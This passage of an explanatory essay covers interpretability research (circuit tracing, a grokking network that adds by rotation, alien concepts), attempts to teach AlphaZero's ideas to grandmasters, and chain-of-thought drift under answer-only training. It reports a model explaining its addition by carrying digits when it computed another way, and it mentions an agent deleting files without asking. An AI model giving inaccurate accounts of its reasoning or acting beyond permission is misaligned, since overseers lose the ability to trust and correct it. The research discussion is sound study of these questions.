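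Radziwiłł's complaint is fair, at least about the files as released. The claim in taz treats two conditions as one, and the proof had already met one of them. A proof that nobody understands can also still have value. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee held only if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true. Such guarantees need the result for Dirichlet L-functions, so they now hold even if nobody can explain why the zeros lie where they do. Ken Ono, another of the mathematicians interviewed, estimated that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis.

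Daniel Litt made a distinction that is useful for judging machine reasoning. He said that people might fail to understand a proof because no one had explained it well, or because it was too complicated to read in a lifetime. He thought that in the first case, many mathematicians would start working on the proof, with help from AI. In the second, they would be more confident of something they already believed, but their working lives would hardly change.

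When it was released, the Riemann proof could have been either. Sernau's version makes the second unlikely, because it is a complete proof that a person could read through within months, though not yet with much understanding. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses offer a more demanding test. If number theorists can prove them one at a time in papers that their students can follow, then the proof lacked only a good explanation. If after years of effort every proof of some hypothesis still runs to tens of thousands of lines that no one can summarise, that part of the proof will remain beyond people in practice, and it would be a sensible place to look for a concept they don't have.

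## Looking inside a model for methods and concepts people lack

Lean's kernel accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without any information about how Claude came to suggest √X theta lifts. To find out how a model arrives at something, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This work, called interpretability, is the main source of evidence about unfamiliar methods and alien concepts.

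### Finding a pattern and changing it

In most of these experiments, researchers locate a pattern in the activations, find out which inputs make it active, change it, and observe what happens to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to complete, the model answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

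Finding the relevant patterns is difficult because a single unit in a network usually responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a replacement model that approximates part of the original's computation using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. To label a feature, they read text that activates it. They found features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", and a path that ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one.

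A path in the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that its earlier answer had depended on an intermediate step about the state.

The last two steps matter because a pattern can be active whenever Texas comes up even if the model never uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern represents a property. The pattern has to carry information about the property, the model has to use that information, and researchers have to be able to make the model mistake one thing for another by altering the pattern. The Texas features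 pass all three. The paper also points out that an explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about its intermediate steps. For example, "it adds the numbers" predicts the answers of both a calculator and a schoolchild, but doesn't describe how either one gets them.

### A network that adds by rotating

An early success involved a very small network. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 80 + 50 is 130, so the answer is 17. People do the same kind of sum when they work out that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

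A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network had learned to turn each number into a rotation. Imagine a dial on which each step of 1 turns the pointer through 14/113 of a full circle:

- 80 steps turn the pointer nine full circles and a further 103/113.
- 50 steps turn it six full circles and a further 22/113.
- Together, the leftover turns make 125/113, which is one full circle and 12/113.
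- 17 steps turn it two full circles and 12/113, so 17 is in the same position as 80 + 50.

The network stores the position of the pointer as a sine and a cosine, and combines two rotations using identities that many people learn at school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Here w is the angle of one step. For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

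A single dial doesn't separate the answers well. On the dial above, eight steps make almost a full circle, so an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network therefore used five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. On the second dial, an answer that is wrong by eight points almost the opposite way and scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

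Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to the dials, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else from its output scores, its loss (a measure of error) fell by 70%, because the parts their explanation left out had been making the answers slightly worse.

They also watched the method develop, which is useful for judging whether a system is reasoning. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a program that had stored the answers would. After around 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The rotation method had been forming inside the network since about round 1,400, while the test results hardly changed. Someone who saw only those results would have thought that the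 network had suddenly switched from looking up answers to calculating them.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues later found two methods in networks trained on this kind of task, which they named Clock and Pizza. It describes Pizza as "unfamiliar, but interpretable", which sums up the unfamiliar-method reading well. No one designed either method for the networks, but people could learn both. Nanda and colleagues warn, however, that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task, and that larger models use many more mechanisms.

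### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues applied their method to ordinary addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses several paths at once. Some features estimate the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Others handle only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

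People also memorise sums of single digits, but at school they learn to carry the one, and they don't usually combine an exact last digit with a rough total. That method is easy to learn, though. To add 47 and 28, you might guess that the total is about 73, notice that 7 + 8 ends in 5, and answer 75, the number closest to 73 that ends in 5. This works as long as your guess is off by less than five.

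When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method works, but they found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition separately, as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers. Someone who relied on the model's explanation would have concluded that it used the ordinary method.

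The addition cases show that a strange method can become intelligible once someone looks inside the model, but not how often this happens, because researchers mostly publish the methods they manage to work out. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their technique gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that they chose their examples from those successes, and that even in these they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

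### The conjecture that few alien concepts matter

The rotation method uses only familiar concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what would happen if some of a model's concepts were unfamiliar. They compare the concepts a machine uses with those a human interpreter has, and note that with effort or a good explanation, people might come to understand some of the concepts they lack. They use the term "alien concepts" only for those that affect the model's computation and that no one can effectively translate into human terms. This corresponds to the stronger claim about xeno-representations, that people could never acquire them.

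Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that few or no alien concepts matter to what a model does. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, and in the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define. The idea resembles David Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that has an explanation.

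Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they do not argue that the principle is true. They argue that interpretability depends on at least the weak version, since researchers could hardly make progress if they couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. This dependence gives researchers a reason to find out whether the principle is true, but it is not evidence for the principle.

Even if the weak version is true, it may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose researchers understood 99% of the variation in an agent's behaviour, but the remaining 1% included the times it deleted files without asking. They would understand most of its behaviour, but not the part its owners cared about most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that someone still has to work out how to measure "most".

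### Do researchers find only what they look for?

The best evidence for Explanatory Optimism is that researchers who look inside models keep finding things they can understand. Pierucci and colleagues think this record is misleading because of how researchers search. A common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from a model's activations. People supply the labels, so a probe can find only distinctions that people already make. Other methods start from a description of a personality trait. Even when a method finds features without labels, researchers usually judge it by whether they can name the features.

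Pierucci and colleagues compare this with Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. A network could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet almost everything people report finding in one looks familiar. They suspect this is due more to how people search than to what the networks contain.

Methods without labels also involve assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features automatically. Using one means assuming that each feature is rarely active and that features combine by addition. If a model stored a concept differently, the autoencoder might split it into meaningless pieces or miss it.

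This is a serious criticism of the claim that models contain only human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they contain others. Researchers also haven't always searched as narrowly as the criticism implies. Nanda and colleagues started with the model's own structure. They noticed that the network's weights and activations repeated at regular intervals, worked out what it was doing from those patterns, and still found trigonometry. Pierucci and colleagues also accept that models trained on human writing should share many human concepts.

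A better place to look might be a model trained on something other than language. Pierucci and colleagues mention networks that process signals from touch sensors or from electronic noses, which record how an array of gas sensors responds over time. These instruments respond differently from human skin and noses, so a network could find distinctions in their signals that nobody has needed to name. A distinction without a name can still have a basis in biology, though. Pierucci and colleagues cite a map of odours, learned by a neural network, that also predicts how receptors and nerves respond in distantly related animals.

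### Steps in the hunt for an alien concept

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say how to find it, reproduce it, and change it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. Similarly, astronomers can record a faint object's coordinates and track it for years before anyone knows what it is.

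Their proposed experiments put identification first, roughly in this order:

1. **Find a candidate.** Look for a pattern that recurs across many prompts and datasets, without deciding beforehand what it should mean.
2. **Change it.** Strengthen the pattern and measure some output, then replace it with a neutral reference state and measure again. Setting the numbers to zero may not remove the pattern's meaning, so the experimenters have to justify the reference they choose.
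3. **Compare it with controls.** Make random changes of the same size, check that the text stays fluent, and try other prompts. Almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes.
4. **Repeat the test on new data.** Fix the procedure in advance, because a search through thousands of patterns and outcomes is bound to turn up coincidences.
5. **Map its surroundings.** Find out which other patterns are close to it, whether it persists from layer to layer, and whether combining it with another pattern gives a predictable third.
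6. **Try to describe it.** A candidate becomes interesting if the pattern stays stable while every description of it is weak or keeps changing.

The output that the experimenters measure can be quite odd. One suggestion is the probability that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a". What matters is that they define it in advance and measure it consistently. For the fourth step, Pierucci and colleagues suggest calculating a Bayes factor:

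BF = P(data | the pattern has a specific effect) / P(data | context and general disruption explain everything)

A value of 20 means that the data are 20 times as probable if the pattern has an effect of its own as if it has none. Even a huge value would not show what the pattern means.

The first five steps are close to good practice in any interpretability experiment, and a pattern that passed them would be a real part of how the model works. The claim that the concept is alien depends on the sixth step, which is the least developed. Pierucci and colleagues don't say how many descriptions have to fail, or how hard anyone has to try to find one that works. They also accept that a pattern with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

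A feature from Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how easily that could happen. Lindsey and colleagues already knew from their work on 36 + 59 that it responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was also active in the middle of a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of an article in the journal *Polymer*. No everyday category covers both, so from these two examples alone the feature resembles the one that Pierucci and colleagues imagined for deceptive promises and deceptive cadences. But both contexts involve the same kind of addition. The astronomical observation started at minute 6 and would probably last 39 minutes, so it would end at minute 45. The article was in volume 36, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so adding the two gives the article's year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9,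 the model changed the year to 1998.

The feature was stable, affected the output, and connected subjects that people treat as separate. Someone who first found it in the citations and never tested it on arithmetic might have called it a xeno-representation.

No one has yet demonstrated an alien concept in a language model. Pierucci and colleagues report no results from their proposed experiments, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts without giving a real example. The nearest known cases are chess ideas that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero, and human players were able to learn from them.

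### Do different models form the same concepts?

If very different models came to represent the world in the same way, the world itself would probably be the reason. People live in the same world, so we might then expect to share many of the models' concepts. Pierucci and colleagues review the debate about whether models' representations are converging in this way.

Huh and colleagues proposed that more capable models tend towards one shared representation of reality, even if they have different training goals and some learn from images while others learn from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić then corrected the usual measures of similarity for model size. Without such a correction, a measure that tends to give larger models higher scores would make growth alone look like convergence. After the correction, they found much weaker evidence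 that whole representations converge, but models still represented the same things as close to each other.

The models that Gröger and colleagues compared seem to agree more on which items are close together than on how distant groups of items are arranged. They are like two maps of a city that show the same shops next to the station and the same houses next to the park, but put the station and the park in different places relative to each other. Gröger and colleagues call their revised view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

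Local agreement between models is some reason to expect common ground with people, who would also put "cat" near "dog", but it can't rule out alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction and people could still have no concept for it. Their agreement would even make the distinction a better candidate for an alien concept, because it would be less likely to be an accident of one training run.

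### Turning activations into words

Some newer methods try to translate activations directly into language. In a natural-language autoencoder, one part writes a description of a model's activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the description is "a bread recipe, about to give the amount of flour" and the reconstruction is close to the original, the description captured most of the information in the activations. Pierucci and colleagues describe the quality of the reconstruction as a measure of how much information the description captured.

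A good score doesn't quite show that people understand the activations, because the two parts might come to rely on odd details of wording that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers could check for this by having someone paraphrase the description and seeing whether the reconstruction is still close. A bad score might mean that the activations are hard to describe, or only that this program describes them badly.

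Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a model, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer stands for the activations at the layer being studied and h_final for those at the last layer. The average is over positions in the text and a thousand prompts, because the effect in any one prompt depends on the context. A pattern that usually makes a model more likely to say "Paris" might make it say "yes" if the question is "Is Paris in France?" The average keeps the general tendency. Applying J to a set of activations and then scoring tokens with the model's usual procedure gives a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say,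 now or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, and several words related to introspection. In other cases, the lens picked up a bug in code the model was reading and the biological function of a protein the model had seen only as a raw sequence.

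Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the activations that can be built by adding together a few of these word patterns. When they suppressed J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic says the model "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions."

This gives Explanatory Optimism some support. If a model's more deliberate reasoning depends on patterns that correspond to ordinary words, it is less likely to rest mainly on concepts people lack. But a word may match a pattern only roughly. "Halfway", for example, may not capture everything the model was tracking. The researchers also found the J-space by searching for patterns that the model could put into words, so they would have missed a second set of patterns that supported reasoning but had no corresponding words.

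### What the unexplained remainder could be

All of these methods leave something unexplained, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. But Anthropic lists speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar among the things that don't involve the J-space, and people can't say how they do these things either. So these gaps don't show that most of what a model does is alien thought.

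The boundary of the J-space is also partly a matter of choice. There are more word patterns than dimensions in the activations, so researchers might be able to build any activation by combining enough patterns. What falls outside the J-space therefore depends on how many patterns they allow, a number that Gurnee and colleagues say is somewhat arbitrary. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can miss a familiar idea whose name takes several tokens.

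Other kinds of remainder have ordinary explanations too.

| What researchers see | What it might be | How they could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The replacement model's activations don't match the original's. | The replacement has too few features, or the wrong kind. | Train a larger or different one and see whether the gap shrinks. |
| A traced path has a step missing. | The step happens in a part of the model that the method doesn't analyse. | Analyse that part separately. |
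| Nobody can label a feature. | It mixes several concepts, or it does routine work such as tracking the length of a line. | Split it up, and test it on very different kinds of text. |
| The lens gives meaningless words for the early layers. | Those layers don't yet contain anything the model could say. | Use a method that doesn't depend on words. |

The first row concerns what Lindsey and colleagues call error nodes. An error node is the difference between the original model's activations and the replacement model's, and they say they can't interpret it. This difference isn't evidence that the model uses concepts people can't understand. If a family's accounts are £40 short at the end of the month, they have probably forgotten some purchases.

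They also give a real example of the second row. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "small", one important influence seems to work by changing which earlier words the model attends to. Their method takes the model's attention as given, so this influence doesn't appear in their diagram, even though people understand the idea of an opposite. They also found that the model often chooses a rhyming word before it starts a line of poetry, but they saw this in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

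An unexplained pattern would be better evidence of an alien concept if it remained after researchers tried larger and different tools, if changing it had specific effects on new data, and if it also appeared in a separately trained model. Researchers could then show people examples of the pattern and ask them to try to learn what it picks out.

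## Trying to teach people what the machine knows

If people study examples of a pattern inside a model and learn to sort new cases as the model does, they can understand the concept, even though it was unfamiliar at first. Most of the evidence comes from board games, where programs are far stronger than people and people's improvement is easy to measure.

### Move 37 and the Go players

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Teachers had long advised against this because it tends to give the opponent solid territory along the side. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1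 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make the move.

That figure measures how unlikely people were to think of the move, not how hard it is to understand. The move was unexpected, but players now explain it in ordinary Go terms, as giving up territory at the side for influence over the centre.

Some players thought the programs had exposed a much deeper failure. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top player, who said after losing to a later version in 2017 that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong". But when researchers replayed 300 years of human games with a similar program, they found that human moves had matched the program's choices more and more often over time, even before such programs existed. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when one of these programs became publicly available.

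The quality of human moves rose too. *Computers and chess masters* reviews a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that quality was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found something close to a comparison group in Korean army Go players, who had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

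To test whether players had only memorised the program's moves, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) left out every human move that matched the program's best choice. The remaining moves had still improved sharply, which suggests that players had learned something more general.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in how they open. His measures concentrate on the first few moves, so they could miss larger changes later in the game. None of these studies identifies a particular idea that players took from a machine, or tests whether they understood it.

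### Choosing the chess ideas to teach

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still identify many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They counted new connections between familiar ideas too, so their search covered much more than alien concepts.

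They selected the ideas in four steps:

1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed slightly in strength, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. Whatever explained the stronger version's choice had probably emerged late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the activations along the line of play that AlphaZero chose (z⁺) with those along worse lines (z⁻). They looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Each such list is a candidate concept, and v·z measures how strongly it is present.
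3. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on others, to see whether it could learn the concept.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept out of patterns from AlphaZero's games, and then out of patterns from human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better.

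The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand.

This selection makes sense for finding something to teach, but it makes the experiment a poor test of the strongest claim about alien concepts. If AlphaZero had a concept that even another version of itself couldn't learn from examples, the third step would have removed it before any grandmaster saw it. We can't tell from the 97.6% how many such concepts there were, because the selection also removed candidates for other reasons. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the requirement that the student not already know the concept, and they say that some candidates applied only to a single position.

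The surviving ideas could also have been too hard for people, because the student network, unlike a person, had the same design as its teacher.

### Four grandmasters before and after

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two had the same set. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

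| Grandmaster | Gain in percentage points | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 42 | none of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 25 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 17 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 9 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 22 | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, but going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a rise of about 9 points.)

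In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which usually loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards. He called another of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural".

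Every player improved, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts seem to imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

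A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group, so the players might have improved because they had practised, because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned to look for strange moves in general. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, as we'd expect if luck played a part in the first round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the players may have been primed to look for counterintuitive moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

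Their experiment with networks did include a control group. Some student networks trained on examples of a concept, while others trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. A control group of grandmasters who studied randomly chosen positions would have made the human result far more convincing.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with more players or a comparison group.

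### A strategy that people rarely found

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran a controlled experiment with 1,155 people and a much simpler task. Participants made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed was worth between −50 and +400 points. To reach the links worth 400, they had to accept losses early on, which people tend to avoid. A learning program found this strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, the same time people spent on six networks.

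The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves before playing on their own. Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

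Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of those populations still had it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone.

This experiment is good evidence that people can learn and pass on a strategy they would almost never have found themselves. But the strategy, "take losses early to reach the big rewards", is easy to understand and takes only a few ordinary words to state. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about concepts that people struggle to grasp even after seeing examples.

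### New words for machine concepts

People often invent words, such as "doomscrolling", for ideas they need to discuss. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for communicating with machines too. They think people and machines divide up the world differently, so describing a machine's concepts in existing words will distort them. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They tested one word that controlled the length of a model's answers and another that made the answers more varied.

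In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave a model a new word and used examples of a concept, such as flattery or incorrect answers, to adjust only the list of numbers that represents the word. Because they left the rest of the model unchanged, they could ask it in English what the word meant. The model described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description, they put it into a prompt and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model's behaviour.

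Some descriptions included "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have similar effects on the model. These might point to a distinction that people don't make. They could also be accidents of training, like the odd wordings that could let a natural-language autoencoder score well without informing a reader.

These experiments taught machines the concepts of length, flattery and wrong answers, which people already understood. Neither experiment attempted the harder half of the proposal, which is teaching a machine's concept to a person. A new word would help people talk about such a concept, but they could use the word for years without being able to tell which new cases it applied to.

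### Using a concept, stating it and trusting the machine

The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's concepts without being able to explain them, as a baker may know when dough is ready without being able to tell an apprentice what to feel for. They found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson, but nobody tested whether they could explain the concepts to another player. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed populations mentioned accepting losses when they described their strategy.

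When someone learns to use a concept, they show that humans can make the distinction it draws. To understand the reasoning, they must also grasp why a conclusion follows. One way to test this is to give a learner's written description of the concept to people who have seen no examples, and measure how well they sort new cases. This would be a human version of the check that Hewitt and Tafjord's team ran on their model.

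Recent work on chess shows that plausible descriptions often fail. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to include a small program that returned "true" for positions where the better move had kept an advantage and "false" for the others. Press and Golubev then tested the program on new positions, including near misses in which the player began with the same good moves but later lost the advantage. "Black has a pawn on d6" fitted one set of examples perfectly, but it was also true of a near miss, so it explained little about why one side was better.

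On this test, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% when Press and Golubev had it choose from ideas it had already tested on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players who compared pairs of explanations preferred those from the second method about 60% of the time, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Press and Golubev didn't check whether reading the explanations improved anyone's play, and they say their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's own reasoning.

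*AI Finds A Way* (2026) predicts that people will learn more easily from superhuman systems now that models can justify their actions in English. The low scores are a reason to test this prediction before relying on it, since a fluent justification may contain nothing a learner can apply to the next position.

People can also follow a machine without learning anything from it. In the network experiment, 90% of the first learners in the mixed populations chose to learn from a machine. They had seen only average scores and did not know who was human, so the choice was sensible, but it shows trust in a track record rather than understanding. To distinguish trust from understanding, a tester could mix in a few wrong answers and attribute them to the machine. A learner who has the concept should object to them, while someone who only trusts the machine will probably accept them.

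### Designing a better test

Suppose a diagnostic system sorts patients by a distinction that has no medical name, and a hospital wants to know whether doctors could learn to make the same distinction.

The choice of learners matters because experts have the background knowledge but also the strongest habits. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they thought only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. The Go results suggest younger people might adapt faster. The hospital should therefore recruit both specialists and trainees, and say in advance which result would count as success.

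It should then divide them at random into three groups. The first would study patients chosen as clear examples of the distinction. The second would spend the same time on patients chosen at random, with the system's verdict on each. The third would take both tests with no lesson in between. If the first group improved more than the second, the doctors would have learned the concept rather than just become used to the system. The third group would show how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

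This takes more people than a study of four. Suppose the first group gets 47% of the final questions right, as the grandmasters did, and the second gets 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs to answer about 260 questions in total. At 12 questions per person, that is 22 people per group, or more if some people are much better than others. Studies of teaching can be far larger. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors on ordinary mathematics and English for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school. It had 2,383 participants and adjusted for their scores on a test taken beforehand. The same design would work for teaching a machine's concept.

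*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having the model teach a person a machine concept through discussion and quizzes, then measuring how accurately the person predicts it for new examples. Those examples need to differ from the teaching examples in ways that test whether the person has learned the concept. The hospital's final test should include patients from clinics that supplied none of the teaching examples, in case doctors have only learned to recognise the paperwork of the clinics that did. It should also include near misses, where the concept seems to apply but doesn't.

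A harder test of the same kind would use Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard positions, and reports that a strong chess network fell towards amateur level at Chess960. Testers would have to confirm that the machine's concept still worked in Chess960 before blaming a learner who couldn't apply it there.

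Learners should have plenty of time, with regular tests along the way. Schut and colleagues gave their busy participants a fixed amount of time, and suggest that people might learn more if they could play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. If the doctors are still improving after six weeks, results taken then would reflect the time limit more than whether people can learn the concept. Mathematicians are still working through the Riemann proof, so their progress in the first fortnight doesn't show the limit of what they can understand.

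### If nobody learns it

If even one person learns a concept, and luck and shortcuts can't explain the success, then the concept isn't beyond all people. A failure has many possible causes. The examples may have been badly chosen, the learners may have lacked some background, or the researchers may have mistaken two unrelated patterns for one concept.

In the network experiment, the strategy died out before the end in six of the mixed populations, but people in the other nine kept it throughout. Someone who had studied only the last generations of the six might have wrongly concluded that people couldn't retain it. For the same reason, the grandmasters' failure to improve on five chess concepts is only weak evidence that people can't learn them.

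If the doctors failed to learn the distinction, the hospital could do more to find out why. It could train a separate network on the same cases the doctors saw. If the network learned the distinction, the examples contained enough information. The hospital could also use the same method to try to teach the doctors an obscure but known medical distinction, without naming it. If they failed at that too, the teaching would probably be at fault. And it could try other ways of teaching, such as lessons from a colleague who had partly learned the distinction, or a program that let doctors alter a patient's results and see when the verdict changed.

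Suppose the network learned the distinction and the doctors learned the obscure one, but the doctors' scores on the machine's distinction stayed at chance for a year under every teaching method. The hospital would then have good evidence that those doctors could not learn the machine's distinction in practice. It would not have shown that nobody could ever learn it, because someone might later think of a better way to teach it.

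## Reading machine reasoning that has drifted from ordinary language

The doctors in the hospital example had to learn from cases because the diagnostic system couldn't put its distinction into words. Many language models write out their working before they answer. People may be able to read this working, but it may not be in a language they understand, and even readable text may not match what the model computed.

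### Why rewarding only the answer lets the text drift

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes everything it wrote in the successful attempts a little more likely.

Suppose the model has to calculate the total price of three notebooks at £4 each and a pen at £2. It might write "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 2 = 14", or "nb 12 pen 14", or the word "marinade" six times. If it answers £14, it gets the same reward in each case.

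Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, express this as a formula. For a problem x, a chain of thought z and a correct answer y, the model's chance of a reward is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

The sum runs over every chain of thought the model could write. Only the total matters, so the model can move from readable texts to unreadable ones without penalty, as long as the unreadable ones lead to correct answers just as often. In supervised training, the model imitates worked solutions and is penalised for departing from their wording as well as from their answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit under the first kind of training but a finite limit under the second.

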